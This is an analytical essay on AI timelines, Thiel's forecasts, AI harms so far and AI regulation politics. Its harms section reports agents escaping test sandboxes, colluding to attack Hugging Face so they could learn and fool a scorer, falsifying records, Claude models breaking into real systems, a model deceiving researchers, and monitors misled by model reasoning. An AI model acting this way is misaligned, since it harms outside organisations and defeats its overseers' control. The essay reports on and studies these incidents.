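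METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence from the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well that evidence supports the estimate. Progress on tests of checkable work may also overstate progress in general.

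METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, although it was much better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked.

### How forecasters responded in 2026

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Its members have since publicly revised their forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and the middle of 2029.

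In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The update defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. He changed his date partly because of new measurements and partly because he decided that such an AI would need to be 80% reliable on one-year tasks, rather than three-year tasks, which was a judgement no measurement could settle. In August the group acknowledged that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up engineers and how much money it earns.

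METR's report on Anthropic then led the forecasters to predict much earlier dates. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The term means AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all the forecasters expected one to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Much of this revision depends on a single estimate, which has a wide range and is based on largely unpublished evidence.

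FutureSearch, which uses AI to make forecasts, gave only about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report by late 2027 that it had crossed one of its own thresholds for automating AI research. The two forecasts don't directly conflict, because another company might automate AI research first, and Google DeepMind's thresholds may differ from the AI Futures Project's definition. Andrew Ng expected slower progress than either forecast, saying in February that AGI was decades away.

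Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake to *AI 2027* and underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 she expected the best time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and METR's November estimate was around a working week. Cotra now works at METR, and people who study AI's dangers for a living may be quicker than others to believe in fast progress, but they can also underestimate it, as she did.

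### How Thiel's predictions have done

Thiel rarely attaches probabilities or deadlines to his predictions, so nobody can calculate a proper accuracy score for him. But enough time has passed to judge some of the predictions.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An end to Moore's Law might delay AI by centuries (2007) | The law slowed, but AI sped up |
| Computers replacing people is a worry for the 22nd century (2014) | Open, but looking much too late |
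| Robots might take middle-class jobs in 100 years, maybe never (2015) | Open, and he has moved away from it |
| AI will solve every US Math Olympiad problem in three to five years (2024) | Right in substance, and early |
| AI will be worse for "math people" than "word people" (2024) | Supported on ability, unclear on jobs |
| AI may be too conventional for important discoveries (2025) | Wrong in mathematics |
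| The AI boom will probably continue (December 2025) | Right after one year |

The Olympiad forecast was his most precise, although he was repeating what others had told him. He had said that AI would solve every problem. In July 2025, 17 months after he spoke, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for which the American contest helps to select a team.

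Thiel's comparison of mathematicians and writers also looks better than it did in 2024, when chatbots were fluent but made mistakes in arithmetic. AI has since advanced furthest where a computer can check the answer, while METR found it worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. But Thiel was predicting who would lose standing and work, and AI's abilities alone don't determine that. AI made the mathematician Alpöge's skill more useful, at least for a time. A copywriter whose clients accept fluent but ordinary prose could lose work to a model that judges philosophical arguments poorly.

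The prediction about Moore's Law failed because Thiel treated growth in the number of transistors on a chip as the only route to faster progress. That growth did slow, but companies bought many more chips, designed them specially for AI and found better ways to train models.

His suspicion about conventional AI was more a doubt than a forecast. As a general claim about important discoveries, it held up for less than 18 months, though it may still be right about fields where results can't be checked quickly.

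### The case for a longer wait

Someone can accept all of these results and still expect AGI to take decades. One reason is that small error rates add up over a long job. If a job has 100 steps and an AI gets each right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 37% of the time. In METR's formula with k at 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish figures for 99%, because measuring them would take many more tasks. At the current rate, the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours about two years later, so unreliability by itself suggests a delay of years. The delay would be longer if the last few errors came from a weakness that further training did not remove.

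Learning on the job may be a harder problem. An accountant who joins a firm gradually learns which clients pay late, whose figures are unreliable and what the partners want. Most current models can read notes from earlier work, but their trained weights stay the same however long they do the job. METR's tasks deliberately leave out knowledge picked up on the job, so a model's time horizon could keep doubling without the model getting any better at acquiring it. Better notes may be enough to solve the problem, but if they aren't, the solution may depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

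Physical work will take longer for a different reason. The internet contains a huge amount of writing but very little data on how much force a plumber applies to a rusty pipe. Robots have to gather that data in the real world, and factories have to build the robots. This is a good reason to expect carpenters to keep their jobs longer than programmers, and it fits the later dates that researchers gave for automating every occupation. It has little bearing on AGI defined as the ability to do intellectual work.

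The most general reason for doubt is that computing, data and money may not keep growing as fast as they have. Developers have already used much of the good writing on the internet. They can generate endless problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer checks the answers, but not in the kinds of judgement that models still do badly. Spending can't keep multiplying either. A company that spent $10 billion on training and tripled the amount every year would need $2.4 trillion after five years, as well as enough power stations to run the computers. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expect computing and research staff to grow more slowly. They expect this to slow progress, not counting the help that AI gives to research.

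If that help is not enough, the chance of AGI in any one year could be highest in the next few years and much lower afterwards. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance for each year from 2027 to 2032, while spending is still growing quickly, and 1% for each year after that. Her median arrival date is about 2052, and she gives a 31% chance that AGI will still not exist in 2100, as Thiel forecasts. But she also gives a 39% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2032.

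## How much harm has AI done or come close to doing so far?

AI could be a threat now even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2100. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' computers though nobody had asked them to, and officials warned that criminals were using AI to attack faster.

There are three kinds of evidence, which people often confuse. Measured harm is observed damage, such as stolen data or a wrongful arrest. A near miss is an event that did little damage but could easily have done much more. An extrapolation is a prediction of future damage based on a test or a trend.

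| Case | Kind of evidence | Damage seen so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Near miss, some measured harm | Private data and credentials exposed |
| Claude models in outside systems | Near miss, some measured harm | User data copied, records deleted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment tests | Extrapolation | None |
| AI attacks on a simulated network | Extrapolation | None |
| Criminals' use of AI | Measured harm, poorly counted | Incidents in several sectors |
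| AI help for novices in biology | Extrapolation | None |
| AI persuasion | Extrapolation | Changed opinions, in experiments |
| Surveillance | Measured harm | Detentions and wrongful arrests |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each operate a computer without supervision. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got past these barriers and broke into the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, though no human had directed them to.

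Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company announced that an AI system of unknown origin had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with its public models, and it reported the break-in to the police. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

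OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days there and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and wrong, but joined anyway.

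The agents were trying to pass a test in which some tasks may have had no permitted solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they expected an automatic scorer to notice. Wijk and colleagues interpret the transcripts as showing that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their results.

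A trivial goal led the agents to carry out a serious attack. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that gathering resources helps with almost any goal, and some of the agents did this on a small scale. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

The damage was limited. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, and a few agents copied private test material to a public page. The agents then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products. The agents' narrow aim probably limited the damage more than OpenAI's safeguards did. Activity against Hugging Face was already falling by the morning of 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the break-in,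 because many agents had reached the end of their runs and the break-in had revealed little about the scorer. The incident counts as a near miss because agents with the same access and a more destructive task could have done far more damage.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what those messages meant.

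The outside investigation has gaps that matter for judging how bad the behaviour was. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, and the questions did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified records the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and the reasoning they read was about fooling the scorer, not people.

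### Claude models in outside systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January, and examined the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each case, the instructions described a fictional target and said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left it connected.

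Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

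In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had revised that view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model wrote more often that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that were given the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had acted recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no cooperation between agents, which makes these cases milder than the one at Hugging Face.

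It is hard to say how often a model would behave like this. The three cases announced in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where the only way to succeed was to go outside the task's limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rate in the 141,006 runs is low partly because most of them gave the model little reason or opportunity to misbehave, while the simulation was designed to provide both. The newer models also acted only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

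*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems in security tests during the summer, and that most of the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

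OpenAI caught another problem before release. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters attributes the decision to alignment tests (September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*) writes that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the limits of its tasks.

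No outsider suffered any harm, so this case shows a safeguard working. It also shows that a more capable model can turn out to be less obedient. Good tests are the only protection against releasing such a model by mistake, and Anthropic admits that its tests had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

### Hacking by people who use AI

People can also misuse a model that does exactly as they ask. The strongest evidence of what they might do comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes an attack on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Designers plant a weakness for the attacker to find in most such exercises, but they planted none in this network and put it through a security review. GPT-6 Astra and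 GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network was Claude Mythos Preview, in April.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

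The conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model more access at the start than the testers intended. A real company might notice an intruder within minutes, as Hugging Face now aims to do. The result is good evidence that the model can get through a well-designed network, but weak evidence about how often it would succeed against alert defenders.

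Safeguards also protect less once similar models are free to download. The Decoder reported in August that open models matched the hacking ability that the best closed models had shown four months earlier. The AI Security Institute put the gap at six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays at four months, anyone could have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra by the spring of 2027. But the institute warns that its comparison can't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

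In September Martin reported that software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November this had started to change. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The agency said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new and the AI's tools gave attackers nothing they could not already obtain.

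Martin's account doesn't count these attacks or estimate their cost, so they can't be compared with ordinary cybercrime. Officials predict much more harm than they have observed. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, on a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency sees more incidents than almost anyone, so its forecast is worth taking seriously, but security agencies also have a reason to give strong warnings when they want organisations to spend more on defence.

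### Help with biological weapons

A biological attack could do far more damage than a stolen database, but AI has caused no measured harm of this kind so far. Some people fear that AI will give untrained people the skills of an expert. In December 2025, AISI announced that the best models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). But someone can know what to do in a laboratory and still lack the practical skill to do it.

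Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance.

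This is the best evidence available against the idea that a chatbot turns a beginner into a biologist. But so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help.

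The trial's other limit is the age of its models. It took place in the summer of 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Newer models may be better at spotting a beginner's mistake from a photograph or a vague description, which is the help a novice needs most. They may also still be unable to teach manual skill. A trial of older models can't settle this, and a new trial takes months to run, so evidence of this kind will usually be about models that companies have already replaced. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from AI help with the literature.

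### Persuasion

AI's power to persuade depends heavily on how people encounter it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people often tell researchers that they have changed their minds but are more careful with their money.

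*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) studied a situation closer to what people usually fear, in which a chatbot secretly pushes a political line while people use it for other purposes. In an experiment with 3,160 people, the chatbot argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

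The two studies are consistent if persuasion takes sustained argument. A chatbot that pushes a view only when the topic comes up may produce just a few sentences on it in eight weeks, whereas an open debate is entirely about that topic. This is reassuring about secret manipulation, since the method that is hardest to notice was also the weakest. Open persuasion is much stronger, but a person has to agree to the conversation, and most people don't regularly debate economic policy with a chatbot.

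If one company's chatbot had this small effect on tens of millions of people, it could still matter, because some elections are decided by less than a percentage point. But the effect was measured on opinions about one policy, not on votes, and a rival chatbot could push the other way.

### Surveillance, the harm that Thiel feared

In 2021 Thiel ranked AI surveillance above AGI as a danger. The evidence on harm done so far supports him. In China's Xinjiang region, police used a computer system that combined personal data to flag people as suspicious. *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees whom the system had flagged, and concluded that most had done nothing illegal. This harm is far greater than any traced to an AI agent that escaped a test.

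AI has also caused harm on a smaller scale in democracies. *Arrested by AI* (Washington Post, 2025) found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after trusting mistaken matches from facial recognition software. In several cases, officers had skipped basic checks, such as asking for an alibi.

Thiel's own company, Palantir, sells tools for this kind of work. Its software combines records that an agency holds in separate places, so that officials can search them all at once. In April 2025 ICE, the American immigration agency, agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a system to help choose whom to deport and track who had left, according to Wired's *ICE Is Paying Palantir $30 Million to Build ‘ImmigrationOS’ Surveillance Platform* (2025). In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described another Palantir tool, which shows ICE officers possible targets on a map, with a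 file on each person and a score for how likely an address is to be current.

Palantir responds to such criticism that its customers control the data, and that its software can restrict and record who looks at them. Those records could make abuse easier to prove than it was with paper files, but they protect people only if someone outside the agency can inspect them and act on the findings. Supporters of deportation would also say that removing someone with no right to stay is not a harm. But an out-of-date address can send armed officers to the wrong family, which is a harm even on their view.

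Much of this technology is older and simpler than the models that alarm AI safety researchers, and some of it is little more than a well-organised database. Language models could extend it by replacing the people who read what others write. Suppose a government wanted to read 10,000 words a day from each of 50 million citizens. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes per citizen, so the government would need more than four million full-time readers. Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a fragment of a word. At ten cents per million tokens, a model could do the same reading for about $24 million a year. It would make mistakes, but these may not matter to a government that wants to frighten people.

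Surveillance is a danger from AI that has already arrived. This strongly supports Thiel's 2021 ranking of the dangers, but it also makes it harder to call AI overrated as a threat. It also weakens the contrast Thiel draws between AI and a totalitarian government, since cheap surveillance would make such a government easier to run.

### Warnings or ordinary security failures?

There are two main interpretations of the break-ins of 2026. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats them as failures of containment. He argues that the security principles of the last 30 years still determine how such cases turn out. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody ordered.

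Considerable evidence supports McKerchar. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. When it tested its new monitors on past cases, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intruders and to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than the usual days. Most of the summer's break-ins relied on familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC says criminals' attacks do too.

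But some details don't fit. OpenAI had found and repaired part of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. By its own timeline, it finished rebuilding the affected system on 8 July, and agents were back on the internet the same day. The agents also found previously unreported security flaws. Zero Energy had stronger controls than AISI's earlier network, and two models still got through, though there were no defenders to stop them. Unlike a control that simply blocks access, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads the reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

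When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company had to run an open model on its own computers instead.

The incidents are warnings of something much worse only if similar behaviour continues as models become more capable. The evidence on that is mixed. In the simulated incident, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 did. But the AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models had. Training seems able to make a model safer or less safe, so greater capability alone doesn't determine whether the behaviour continues.

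A more capable model can do more harm when it ignores its limits. A weak one wastes some computing time, but one that can compromise a company's network in five hours may do serious damage before anybody looks. McKerchar could be right about the remedy and OpenAI about the danger, because both want better isolation and monitoring. Their views would conflict only if someone took "ordinary" to mean that organisations will isolate and monitor models without special effort. OpenAI and Anthropic both left their models connected to the outside world while deliberately testing them for hacking, even though they had plenty of money and knew more about the models than almost anyone else. Many hospitals and town councils run older software and have far fewer staff.

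## Is the political response to AI a greater danger than AI?

The break-ins of 2026 strengthened the case for controlling AI, but Thiel thinks control would be worse than the danger. He usually argues this in biblical terms, although hardly any of the argument depends on religion. In secular form it runs:

1. People who fear a catastrophe will give power to anyone who promises them peace and safety.
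2. Only a world authority could stop a technology everywhere.
3. A world authority would become a tyranny that nobody could escape or overthrow.
4. It would also end economic growth, leaving people to fight over what already exists.
5. AI is the only important technology still advancing quickly.
6. So stopping AI would do more harm than AI is likely to do.

Thiel made most of this argument in October 2024, in a two-part interview for the Hoover Institution. He saw some truth in all the usual fears, from nuclear war to AI weapons, and complained that most campaigners worry about only one. He wanted to put them in a room to argue over which dangers matter most, and again asked them to add totalitarian world government to the list. By the second part, he thought people should worry far more about that danger than about the others, "because no one's worried about it".

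Neglect is a poor reason to rank a danger first. It can make extra work on a danger more worthwhile, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. People may neglect world government because they see so little sign of it. The United Nations, for example, has no army of its own and can't tax anyone.

Thiel's better reason is that a world tyranny might be permanent. Foreign armies defeated Hitler, and East Germans could compare their lives with those in the West, but a world state would have no other countries to defeat it or be compared with. Thiel wondered what tax rates it would set once nobody could move away, and compared it to an East Germany with no escape. A permanent tyranny would ruin humanity's prospects, so it would be an existential risk even if it killed nobody.

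### What Thiel means by the Antichrist

Thiel told the Hoover Institution that one can think of the Antichrist as a type of person like Nero or Napoleon, a system like communism, or the final dictator of a world state. The Antichrist imitates Christ, so Thiel expects him to look like a great humanitarian and philanthropist, perhaps even an effective altruist.

Thiel draws on two novels from the early 20th century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic leader takes over the world. Neither novelist explains convincingly why everyone submits. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supplied that explanation in 1945, because a leader could now promise protection from a believable catastrophe. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things, he and Sam Wolfe find the same idea in the comic *Watchmen*, where a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions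 of people and frightens the Americans and Soviets into forming a world government.

According to Thiel, the Antichrist's slogan is "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. The New World calls this reading contested. In the verse, people are talking of peace and safety when destruction suddenly comes. That sounds like a warning against complacency, which would apply to someone who plays down AI's dangers at least as well as to someone who raises the alarm.

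Thiel's attacks on safety campaigners come from his lectures. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) reports that he called AI's critics "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel considers them naive rather than wicked, because they are helping to build institutions that a tyrant could later use. Lichtenberg also says that Thiel and Wolfe's July 2026 essay portrays the Antichrist as a technology regulator. But the essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI.

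### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Among his secular opponents, Thiel most directly attacks Nick Bostrom, for his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear bombs need materials that are very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by heating sand in a microwave oven. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

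The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this phrase for a world where governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and people's motives vary so much that some will do terrible things.

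Bostrom considers four possible solutions: restricting technology, making people's motives less varied, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. Thiel treats these options as Bostrom's recommendations. He told the Hoover Institution that Bostrom's solution was a world government with very effective policing that would force people not to hold overly diverse views.

Bostrom's conclusion is more limited. He argues that stronger policing and global governance would protect against many possible black balls, which is a reason to want them. He says the strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is, and he doesn't assert that it is true. He also acknowledges that stronger policing and global governance could help despots. Still, Thiel has grounds for alarm, because Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while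 computers and officials watch for signs of danger, and he estimates that it would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

Different black balls would also need different remedies. To stop people making bombs in their kitchens, governments would have to monitor people's homes. If only a few large organisations could do the damage, governments could monitor those organisations and leave everyone else alone. AI in 2026 is closer to the second case, because training a leading model takes computing power that few companies can afford. When Thiel says that stopping AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere", he assumes that anyone can build a dangerous system.

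That may become true. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. After ten years, it would cost about $17,000. A government that began by inspecting five companies would have to inspect millions of people, find another defence or give up. This is the best support for Thiel's fear that modest controls will grow, though ten years is also a long time to prepare defences.

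Thiel accepts much of Bostrom's dilemma but prefers the risks of technology to those of a world government. He doesn't argue that technology is safer than Bostrom thinks. He could add that a world government would want dangerous weapons for itself, to stay in power, and that nobody could make it keep to its original purpose. Thiel suspects that a world state would fail at its main task and that "the AI still goes mad", in which case people would have given up their freedom without gaining safety.

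### Can anyone restrain a technology without ruling the world?

Thiel's main examples of worldwide restraint come from two American agencies. He told Ross Douthat that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in effect regulates drugs for the whole world, because other countries defer to it, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for reactors. He said a company can't design a small reactor and simply build it in Argentina, because nobody would trust the Argentine regulator. He likes to say that if the FDA's rules for drugs applied to video games, people would still be playing *Pong*, the 1972 tennis game.

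These examples support his fear of stagnation much better than his fear of tyranny. Neither agency governs other countries or has turned the United States into a dictatorship. If they really have slowed medicine and nuclear power around the world, a national agency can restrain a technology without a world government. Their influence is also limited, since Europe has its own drugs agency and China has built dozens of reactors under its own regulator.

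The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example. Every member of the United Nations joined it without giving up its own government. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Limiting AI would be harder, because manufacturers had substitutes for the gases, while a country that restrains its AI may lose a military advantage.

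American AI laws are far milder than a ban. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the rules in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the audit law in Illinois.

| Law | In force | Main duties of large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
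| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 |

None of these duties requires a company to get permission before training a model. New York's act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

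Thiel could reply that strict regulation often starts this way, and the history of the FDA supports him. In 1906 American drug makers mainly had to label their products honestly. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, a 1938 law required drug makers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress also required drug makers to prove that their drugs worked. Disasters led to stricter rules, as Thiel expects them to do for AI. But while American drug regulation has become strict and slow over more than a century, it has not led to a world government.

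Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed, would go further than the state laws, because it would slow the technology itself. Companies could start slowing down without a world authority, but they could not continue for long by themselves. If the leaders were four months ahead and halved their pace while their rivals did not slow down, the rivals would catch up in eight months. The leaders would then have to speed up again, accept second place or persuade their rivals, including those in China, to join the slowdown.

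An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave two governments in place, and either could withdraw. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people who don't believe in free trade should negotiate trade treaties, because they will pay attention to the details. By the same reasoning, a government should have someone who distrusts AI regulation negotiate an AI treaty, and that person could insist on strict limits on inspectors' powers. Thiel has not proposed this. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, he and Wolfe reject both Antichrist and Armageddon in favour of a "narrow, third way", but they don't describe it.

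A voluntary slowdown would carry a different political risk. If the heads of a few companies can agree on how fast AI advances, they may also be able to keep newcomers out. Thiel himself has worried about this kind of concentration.

### Why would restraining a modest technology cost so much?

Thiel compares AI to the internet, yet he thinks restraining it would be a disaster. He could reconcile these views by arguing that little else is advancing. If AI contributes one percentage point of annual growth, banning it would remove a quarter of the growth in an economy that would grow by 4% without a ban, but two-thirds in one that would grow by only 1.5%.

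Thiel most fears the political effects of stagnation. In the Hoover interview, he granted that new technologies are dangerous but called a society with no growth even more dangerous. When an economy stops growing, one person can gain only if another loses, and he expects such a society to become nastier and more autocratic. Germany in the early 1930s fits this prediction, but Japan and Italy have remained democracies despite long periods of weak growth. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s, and Italy's output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. Both could trade with growing countries, though, so they don't show how a stagnant world would behave.

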